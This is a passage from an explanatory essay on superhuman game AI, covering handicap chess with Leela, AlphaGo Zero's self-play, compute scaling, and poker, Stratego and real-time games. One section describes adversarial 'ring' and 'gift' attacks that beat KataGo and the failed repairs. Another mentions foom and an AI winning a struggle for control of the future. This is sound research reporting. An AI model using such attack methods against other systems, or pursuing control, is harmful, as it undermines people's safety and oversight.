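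The version of Leela that lost to Navara dealt with this through a setting called contempt, which makes the program judge positions as if its opponent were weaker. But its evaluation network had been trained on ordinary chess and performed badly when several pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* says the network seemed to hallucinate missing bishops back onto the board.

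The developers then trained networks specifically for handicap games. In Kaufman's forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developer Kolby Mcgowan explains that one network plays a piece down against another that imitates human play. They never swap sides, so the first network learns both how to play from behind and how people tend to respond. The developers have used between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network. Training from scratch would have taken millions, but they started from networks that already played chess very well.

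The third change was to the search, the process of looking ahead through possible moves. Leela explores one line of play at a time and keeps count of how often it has visited each move. At every position it next explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the lines that went through that move, P is how promising the network thought the move was at first sight, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n is the number of visits to this one, and c is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has neglected. As visits build up, the search concentrates on the moves that turn out best. It does this for both sides, so the longer Leela searches, the better the replies it expects from its opponent.

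*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) keeps the rule for the program's own moves but stops applying it to the opponent's after a set number of visits. From then on, the search picks the opponent's replies in the same proportions as before, so the program looks further ahead for its own moves while still treating the opponent as fallible. If the limit is ten visits and the search has tried one reply six times, another three times and a third once, the program will keep assuming that the opponent plays them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, even if further search shows that the first is a blunder.

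Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, more computing power made Leela play worse past a certain point, because the search accounted for better replies and rejected moves that set traps. Search-contempt let it keep improving and added about 150 rating points in online games against people. The problem isn't fully solved, since Mcgowan says a long enough search still refutes Leela's traps, so Leela stops playing them.

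Another part of the method is to avoid exchanging pieces. As Kaufman points out, a side with 8 points of material against 9 is better off than one with 4 against 5, though both are one point behind. Keeping more pieces on the board also gives the opponent more ways to make a mistake.

Much of Leela's progress at handicap chess therefore came from adapting it to opponents who make mistakes, and only part came from better chess in general. There is disagreement about how much of the progress is specific to human opponents. One forum member thought Leela's tricky style would probably fail against other programs. Kaufman disagreed, because the side that is behind should avoid exchanges against any opponent. But his tests used programs trained on human games, and he expected a smaller advantage against traditional ones.

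Two programs equally strong in even games can thus have very different leads over people, depending on what their developers trained them to do. Handicap chess still seems to have room for improvement, even if ordinary chess is running out of it. Leela's developers expect progress in handicap chess to stay much faster than in the standard game.

### An amateur against an ordinary engine

titotal's experiment shows how much this adaptation matters. titotal, a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100, took on the ordinary version of Stockfish 14 with various pieces missing. On equal terms, the Elo formula would have given a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million.

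titotal lost only one game in ten at queen odds. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, each side won two games. Rook odds were far harder, even though a rook is nominally worth just one point less than two bishops. titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more before winning one. The missing rook would have done little in the opening, so Stockfish could attack with almost its full force, and most of titotal's advantage had gone by the time the extra rook came into play.

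Leela is a much tougher opponent than Stockfish at queen odds. According to Leela Chess Zero, it performs at a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time control. titotal's Lichess ratings were 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid. A player rated 1600 has an expected score of about 9% against one rated 2000, whereas titotal scored roughly 90% against Stockfish. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because titotal may have taken longer over each move than Leela's opponents could. But the difference is so large that it's risky to judge how big a head start people need from an ordinary program's results, since the program may not be using much of its ability.

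### Where the head start still wins

titotal's strategy was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds the human side starts with 39 points of material against 30, which is 30% more. After both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, or 50% more, and the program has fewer pieces with which to set traps.

In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes a more refined version of the same plan. In the second game he exchanged queens early, even though he lost a pawn by doing so. By the end of the first day he had decided that simplifying mattered more than finding the objectively strongest move. On the second day he used the Stonewall Dutch, an opening in which Black builds a wall of pawns across the centre. This prevented most of the tactics that programs are good at. It also favoured knights, and Smerdon had one more knight than Komodo. He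 won all three games that day.

A blocked position can also save a much weaker player from defeat. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur, played 14 games against Leela at the same handicap and speed. He won none but drew five, as many as Nakamura. In two of the draws he posted, he locked up the pawns and moved his king back and forth until the game ended. But blocked positions can help Leela too. In the queen-for-knight games, it often played to block the board so that its opponents couldn't see how to win without giving back material. The people who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

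Extra thinking time helps people more than getting rook odds instead of knight odds. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in long games, a difference of nearly 600 points. Its developers estimate that going from knight odds to rook odds lowers the rating a person needs to break even in long games by only about 200 points. In one-minute games at queen odds, Leela scored 81% against some of the fastest players on Lichess. According to Kaufman, one extra second per move is enough for the best of them to come out ahead. Kaufman, who is 78, says he generally loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz but generally wins when he has more time.

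Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 at knight odds with an hour on his clock. He won the first two games. After the first day, the developers raised Leela's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, and it scored more than half the points from then on, though Kaufman acknowledged that this could be coincidence. Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman's account in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a thread that also contains the one-minute results.

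Even then Leela took only about a second and a half per move. In all these games, slower time controls meant that the humans thought for longer, while the program used almost no extra time. The results therefore show how much people gain from thinking longer, but not whether they would gain more than the program if it also thought for longer.

People can beat Leela at any speed if they get a large enough handicap, but weaker players need a very large one. Kaufman thought people rated below 1500 might need Leela to start without its queen and both rooks.

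### Who plays, and who keeps the score

Most of the evidence comes from volunteers, who choose when to play and when to stop. Nakamura planned to play three games but played 16 because he wanted a second win. He also talked to his audience throughout, though he regularly wins online tournaments while doing so. Xiong achieved his winning score after many other players had tried and failed, so his score is better evidence of the best human result than of a typical one.

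Online ratings add another uncertainty because the same performance is rated differently on each scale. Leela's performance rating in the slower queen-for-knight games was 2582 on the International Chess Federation's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects to using blitz at all. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he argues that simple oversights are too common at that speed for the results to prove anything, and asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He expects Leela to perform several hundred points lower in long games, which fits the results from Jerusalem.

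Kaufman is the main source for many of these results, and he also tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers. Lichess keeps a public record of the games, so other people can check the scores. The break-even ratings are harder to check because they depend on his judgement about which games to count and how to convert between scales.

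## Why game programs pull away: self-play, search and computing power

Leela learned chess through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Its developers took the method from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. In 2017, those two went from making random moves to beating the strongest existing programs within hours or days.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network assigns each move a probability, based on how promising it seems, and estimates who is winning on a scale from −1 (certain defeat) to +1 (certain victory). The search works like Leela's and counts its visits to each move.

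Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The program then explores 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and the second move turns out better than it first looked. The search ends with 300 visits to the first move, 1,200 to the second and 100 to the third, or 19%, 75% and 6%. Early in the game, the program picks its move at random in those proportions, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. Later in the game, it plays the most visited move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

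Every position from the game then becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, v is the network's estimate of who would win and z is the actual result, +1 or −1, so the term penalises bad forecasts. In the second, p is the probability the network gave a move and π is the share of the search's visits that the move received. This term is summed over all the moves and is smallest when p and π match. The third term penalises large network parameters θ, which helps stop the network from memorising its examples.

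After training, the network will give the second move a probability closer to 75% before any search. The next search starts from this better guess, so the same 1,600 continuations produce an even better answer for the network to learn. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes each round as a small improvement that also raises the quality of the games used in the next round.

The loop works only if the search chooses better moves than the network would alone. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, explains why it usually does. It is easy to tell who is winning when a game is nearly over, and a network can learn this even from random games on a small board. The search carries those judgements back to earlier positions, where it is much harder to see who is ahead. But if the network misjudges the final positions,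 the search carries the errors back too, and may choose worse moves than the network would have alone. Jang thinks this can happen when programs resign so early that they lose the ability to judge finished games, and suggests making them play some games to the end.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, because the opponent is a copy of the program and improves with it. A beginner that played only champions would lose every game, whichever moves it tried, and would learn little from the results. Against an evenly matched opponent, better moves can change who wins.

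### Why human play sets no limit

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by learning to imitate human players. To see what difference this made, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on expert human games. It became very good at predicting human moves, getting 60.4% of them right. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting them, but beat the human-trained program within its first 24 hours of training.

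A network trained only to imitate people is rewarded for choosing the move a person would choose, even when a better one exists. AlphaGo Zero's training instead rewards moves that its search rates highly and moves that win. The program rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some in favour of new ones. It learned about "ladders", zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although people learn about them early.

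### From random moves to a rating of 5,185

The table combines two training runs. The first lasted three days. The second lasted 40 days and used a network about twice as deep. AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master is the one that won 60 online games against professionals. The 21-day figure comes from Discover magazine.

| Training time | AlphaGo Zero's play |
|---|---|
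| Start | Random moves |
| 3 hours | Grabs stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Shows a grasp of territory and of which groups can survive |
| 36 hours | Passes AlphaGo Lee |
| 72 hours | Beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| 21 days (second run) | Passes AlphaGo Master |
| 40 days (second run) | Beats AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

In a tournament between programs, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Its 1,446-point lead over AlphaGo Lee implies odds of about 4,100 to 1 of winning a game, but those odds apply only to games between programs.

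The second run gained fewer points per day as training went on, but its gain per doubling of training time fell only slightly. If it passed AlphaGo Lee's level on about the third day, it gained roughly 60 points a day until day 21 and 17 a day after that, so the curve flattens towards a plateau when plotted against days. But going from three days to 21 multiplies the training time by seven, while going from 21 to 40 doesn't quite double it. Per doubling, the run gained about 400 points in the earlier period and 350 in the later one.

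AlphaGo Zero learned in fewer days than a person, but it played far more games. It played 4.9 million in the three-day run, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years.

### The same method in chess and shogi

Go suited the method unusually well, because the rules are nearly the same everywhere on the board and no game in these experiments ended in a draw. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues therefore tried a more general version, AlphaZero, on three games. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

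| Game | Training time to pass an earlier champion | Final match (won–drawn–lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28–72–0 against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90–2–8 against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60–0–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. AlphaZero still had to learn each game separately, from scratch.

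By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's final lead was about 100 points in chess and 400 in shogi. AlphaZero passed Stockfish less than halfway through its chess training, so the rest of the training added only about 100 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale in chess, so the chess figure may understate the lead.

The four hours also understate the effort. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, which would have taken one chip more than two years. Training now needs far less computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that his program KataGo needed a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. In 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, it surpassed a program that had trained for two weeks on thousands of chips. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that such savings may not carry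 over fully from one game to another. But according to Jang, a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took DeepMind a team of researchers and millions of dollars.

However, a program can also reach the top without learning from scratch. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652 and Leela's as 3444. Stockfish now uses a neural network too, but a small, fast one that first learned from an earlier version's evaluations.

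### How much of the strength is in the search

AlphaGo Zero's network can play without search by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. After 40 days of training, it plays very well this way, with a rating of 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Search adds more than 2,000 points, raising the rating to 5,185.

DeepMind later tested how well a network could play chess without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million games between people, which produced about 15 billion evaluations. They then trained networks to predict these evaluations. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, which used a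 different rating scale, it was rated 2299.

With the same short thinking time it had used as the teacher, Stockfish was rated 2711 in that tournament, about 400 points above the network. Making the network bigger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and then doubling the size added 40. Adding search to an existing network helped much more, raising AlphaZero from 1992 to 2470 and Leela from 2418 to 2858.

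Leela's networks have improved since then. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a newer network playing without search won all five games against a person rated above 2100. These networks are trained through self-play, which has an advantage over learning from a fixed teacher because the teacher is the search, which improves whenever the network does.

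### Rating gains per doubling of computing power

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how computing power affects performance in the game Hex by varying computing power while keeping everything else the same. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Hex is useful because a bigger board makes it harder without changing the rules, and because a program called MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played them against each other.

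On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training followed an S-shaped curve. At first, the programs played at random and extra computing power made no difference. The rating then climbed by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, until it levelled off at perfect play. It made no sudden jumps that might have come from a key insight.

On the climbing part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that a simple contest gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers, one for each unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the other has two thirds of the total, and so has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Perhaps a Hex program is in effect picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size depends on its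 computing power, but Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that a constant rating gain for each multiplication of computing power is the same thing as a power law in playing strength. If a tenfold increase adds k points, a program with C₁ units of computing power plays one with C₂ at odds of

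(C₁ / C₂)^(k/400)

When k is 500, as in Hex, doubling the computing power gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, compared with about 1.5 to 1 at the slope Thompson and colleagues found for chess.

If computing power grows exponentially, the formula gives a rating that rises in a straight line and odds that grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a program with Hex's slope would gain 500 points a year, and its odds against a fixed opponent would multiply by 18. With the chess slope, the odds would multiply by four. The computing power of human brains has no comparable growth, so the program's lead over people would widen at nearly the same rate. But sustaining these gains takes exponentially more computing power. Ten doublings require 1,024 times the original amount, and if the supply stops growing, the rating gains from this source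 stop too.

A program can't improve beyond perfect play, and how soon it gets there depends on the size of the game. Jones's program took just under three hours on one graphics card to reach nearly perfect play on a 9×9 board. Adding a row and a column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. If that held up to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much computing power as on the 9×9 board.

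Computing power during play can partly replace computing power during training. Jones found that with ten times as much training, a program could search about one-fifteenth as much and play equally well. Developers can therefore use more computing power once, in training, and less in every game afterwards, or do the opposite.

### Old programs on new computers

In chess, the gain from each doubling shrinks as programs get stronger. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, took a single program, Stockfish 8 from 2016, and repeatedly halved the number of positions it could examine per move. The results group naturally into three ranges:

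| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

The last doubling added only 14 points. At least part of this slowdown came from the limits of Stockfish 8 rather than those of chess, since newer versions of Stockfish are much stronger. In a similar test of Houdini 3, the gain per doubling stayed above 70 points until about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gain had dropped below that at about 1 million. Frequent draws may also have made the last gains look smaller.

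Better programs can make up for slower computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. The 2021 tests moved the estimated date to 1997, the year Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. Actual desktop programs reached that level only in about 2006.

Hippke then ran the reverse experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), and found that a 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power to match a 2021 version. Good desktop computers had become only about eight times faster over those years. Hippke concluded that faster computers explained 30–50% of the rating gain and better programming the rest. The range is wide because the total gain depends on the rating list, and all the test games were fast.

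A plan to compare Stockfish with a much older program, Rebel 6, failed because Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero became evidence in a long-running debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether one AI system could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world put together, a scenario they called "foom".

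In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that human skill at Go had been far below what was possible, because AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. The program was also simple and came from a single laboratory, whereas he understood Hanson to expect progress to depend on specialised parts from many companies. Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far beyond them in two years, which was faster than Yudkowsky had expected, even though no program had redesigned itself.

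Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything it needs by playing. But people had also known the rules for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days. He thought the remaining argument for slow progress was that some facts about the real world are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. He wanted people to state that assumption openly and look for evidence against it.

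Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and as little evidence about how many such tools a broadly capable AI would need. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad AI to do the same. In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared a Go program to one firm's product, which a single invention can transform, and human-level AI to a nation's economy, which grows through a great many small inventions. He said a good way to convince him would be a dataset of software projects in which some kind of AI showed unusually large and general advances.

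Yudkowsky was right that Go could be played far better than the best people play it, but that alone doesn't show that the same is true of running a company or curing a disease. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced two months later, weakened Hanson's objection a little because one method now worked in three games. General language models have weakened it much more. In 2017 Hanson thought that, at past rates of progress, AI might need centuries to match people across the whole economy, but by one estimate models passed experts on technical benchmarks in 2025. However, those models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they don't support Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI can do without accumulated human knowledge.

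### What the loop needs

Silver and colleagues list everything they gave AlphaGo Zero besides the network and the search. It had the exact rules, including which moves are legal and what position each move leads to. It also had a scoring rule, the layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. AlphaZero didn't use that last fact, but the self-play loop can't run without rules and a score.

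Exact rules make a perfect simulator possible, but the simulator must also be fast. If an average game lasted 200 moves, at 0.4 seconds each, the 4.9 million games would have taken one machine more than 12 years. DeepMind finished them in three days by playing many games at once. If each game were instead a laboratory experiment that took a day, running them one after another would take more than 13,000 years, and running them in parallel would require thousands of laboratories. An AI can simulate some experiments, but if the simulation is wrong, what the AI learns may not work in reality.

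The loop also needs a way to score each result automatically. Go as people play it doesn't quite provide one, because the players have to agree that the game is over and which stones are lost. A computer can't rely on such an agreement, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with a stricter scoring rule that requires no judgement. Computer-checked proofs offer something similar in mathematics. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether a peace treaty was wise, and people may still disagree about it decades later.

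The final result is less useful for training without a search that can improve each step. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, notes that the simplest way to train a language model on problems with known answers uses only whether the final answer was right. The model may have written more than 100,000 words or word fragments to reach that answer, and the training process has to identify which of them helped. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, provides a better suggestion for every move, even in games the program loses.

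Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see everything. Self-play has also worked in poker, where players hide their cards, but the methods needed more help from people. Practice against a copy of oneself may be poor preparation for a negotiation, where both sides can gain and the other side may think quite differently.

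Finally, a program can pull away only if the game allows better play than humans already manage. Noughts and crosses doesn't, because people can play it perfectly, but Go left enough room for AlphaGo Zero to keep improving for more than a month.

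## Where people still beat game programs, learn from them or add to them

A program that learns only by playing itself never faces an opponent that is looking for its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues built such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move and was already much stronger than the best human players.

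The adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. By the Elo formula, its 97% score against KataGo should put it about 600 points above KataGo, far out of any amateur's reach. But the formula assumes that a player who beats KataGo will also beat the people KataGo beats. Here, KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A rating lead therefore reflects results against ordinary opponents and may not hold against one that has found a weakness.

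### The ring attack in Go

In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Extra search protected KataGo only partly. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

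A person can use the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

The same weakness turned up in other programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

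In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it recovered. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later networks:

| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Wins for a newly trained ring attack |
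|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the percentages don't show whether KataGo was becoming safer. Search helped in some cases. According to *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's account of the work, the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. But Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack on that network, which they call the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid it. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move.

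Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, found another variation on the ring and won 81% of games at 512 positions a move. People see little difference between these variations and can easily defend against all of them, but what the program learned from one did not carry over well to the next.

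The other defence was to use a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, instead of the type that all the vulnerable programs shared. The resulting program played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks. That leaves self-play as a likely cause, because both sides judge the board in the same way and nothing steers play toward positions that both misjudge.

The newest network in these experiments is from May 2024. Training on known blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, and KataGo announced stronger networks in March and April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo's new transformer networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It is not yet known whether they resist a newly trained attacker, and the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that a transformer alone would solve the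 problem. However, Wang and colleagues found that repaired networks take more computation to attack, so enough training might eventually make attacks impractical.

### Chess positions that programs misjudge

Chess programs have blind spots too. The best known are fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces can hold out forever because the other side can't break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra rooks that can't achieve anything while Black moves the king back and forth. A person can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish's evaluation showed White winning until its search reached the point where the game would end because 50 moves had passed without a capture or a pawn move.

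*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar puzzles, most of which people can solve. AlphaZero solved about 4% of them, even when it explored a million continuations per position. The researchers then let it start its practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the answers, and its score rose to 96%. So the program could learn these positions, but its earlier self-play had not produced anything like them. As in Go, training on some positions helped little with others. After practising on one puzzle devised by the physicist Roger Penrose, AlphaZero scored only 12% on another.

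Game programs can misjudge positions from real games as well as strange, artificial ones. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a position from a master-level game in which Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. Once the move was on the board, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move allowed a quick checkmate.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that none of this stops Stockfish from easily beating every human player. By analogy, an AI system could win a struggle for control of the future while still failing at some puzzles that people find easy. One reader replied that the fortress problem persists partly by choice. Stockfish's volunteers accept a change only if it holds up in a long series of test games, and fortresses are so rare that code to detect them had not been worth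 adding. The developers have since made Stockfish 18 significantly better at evaluating fortresses than earlier versions.

The argument works for chess because opponents can seldom steer the game into a blind spot and the damage is usually small. A program that misjudges a fortress tends to draw a game it had evaluated as winning. In Go, the attacker can bring about the ring in almost every game, and the program then loses. The harm from blind spots therefore depends less on their number than on whether an opponent can find one and force the program into it. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals had used it, before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack. They needed a specially trained program to find it.

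### Poker and the effect of luck

Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so the better player wins most of the time, whereas in poker a beginner can beat a champion over an evening.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, recount how the program Libratus beat champion players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It won about 15 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand). Libratus used the "overbet", a bet larger than the pot, which was not then part of top-level play. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables, winning about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

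Whether that lead looks tiny or overwhelming depends on the length of the match. Suppose that luck typically moves the score by 15 big blinds in a single hand. Over n hands the effect of skill grows in proportion to n, while the effect of luck grows only with √n:

| Hands | Expected gain (big blinds) | Typical swing from luck | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 150 | 54% |
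| 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 84% |
| 120,000 | 18,000 | 5,200 | Over 99.9% |

The program's skill is the same in every row. A small advantage per decision may add up to a very large one for a business or an army that makes thousands of similar decisions, but it may be hardly visible in a decision made only once.

Luck also limits how large a rating lead can get. If chance alone settled a fifth of all games, even a perfect player would lose one game in ten. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, and more skill could not increase that lead.

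### Stratego and hidden information

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in hold'em. Methods that work for poker depend on keeping track of what the opponent might hold, which is impossible at that scale.

DeepMind's program DeepNash reached third place on Gravon, an online Stratego site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The best human players stayed ahead until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It learned by self-play at a cost of a few thousand dollars. During a game, it generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out its candidate moves against each of them.

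Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. That is a score of 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. It also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

Stockfish's rating lead of more than 800 points in chess doesn't mean that Ataraxos is less far ahead in skill. As Sokota and colleagues explain, a strong Stratego player has to act partly at random, since a predictable player reveals where the pieces are. Some of those gambles fail, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, because the only strategy that nobody can exploit is to choose each option a third of the time, and that averages 50% against every opponent. A program can therefore play such a game perfectly and have no lead. To gain one, it has to exploit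 its opponent's habits, which may make its own play exploitable.

The match was also a modest test for weaknesses like KataGo's. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for one, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win. He didn't find a reliable way to beat it, but 20 games is a very short search compared with the training that produced the attack on KataGo.

### StarCraft II, Dota 2 and the effect of speed

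In real-time games, players act at the same time, so a faster player can do more. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked players, with limits on how quickly it could give commands. This placed it among the elite but didn't show that it was better than the very best players. In the same year, OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, most of whom were not professionals. Both sides could choose from only a small share of the game's characters. The two programs' public matches ended in 2019, so these results are weak evidence of how far ahead AI could be in these games today.

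More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play Generals.io, a simpler war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that training took seven days on four graphics chips. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, which correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points.

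Speed can make such a lead look larger than the program's advantage in strategy. A program that gives commands faster than a person can may win with mediocre plans. Generals.io removes that advantage by allowing each player one move per half-second turn. But people still have to decide within half a second, and handicap chess shows how much better they play with more time. Luck probably makes the lead look smaller, because the maps are random and each player has to guess where the other's base is. A score from a real-time game combines all these effects, and only a match under different time limits could separate them.

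### What Go professionals learned from the programs

The gap also depends on how well people play, and in Go they have improved. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line from the edge, though players learn from childhood to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Professionals now play such moves. They also use some of the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero invented, as its lead developer David Silver recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues.

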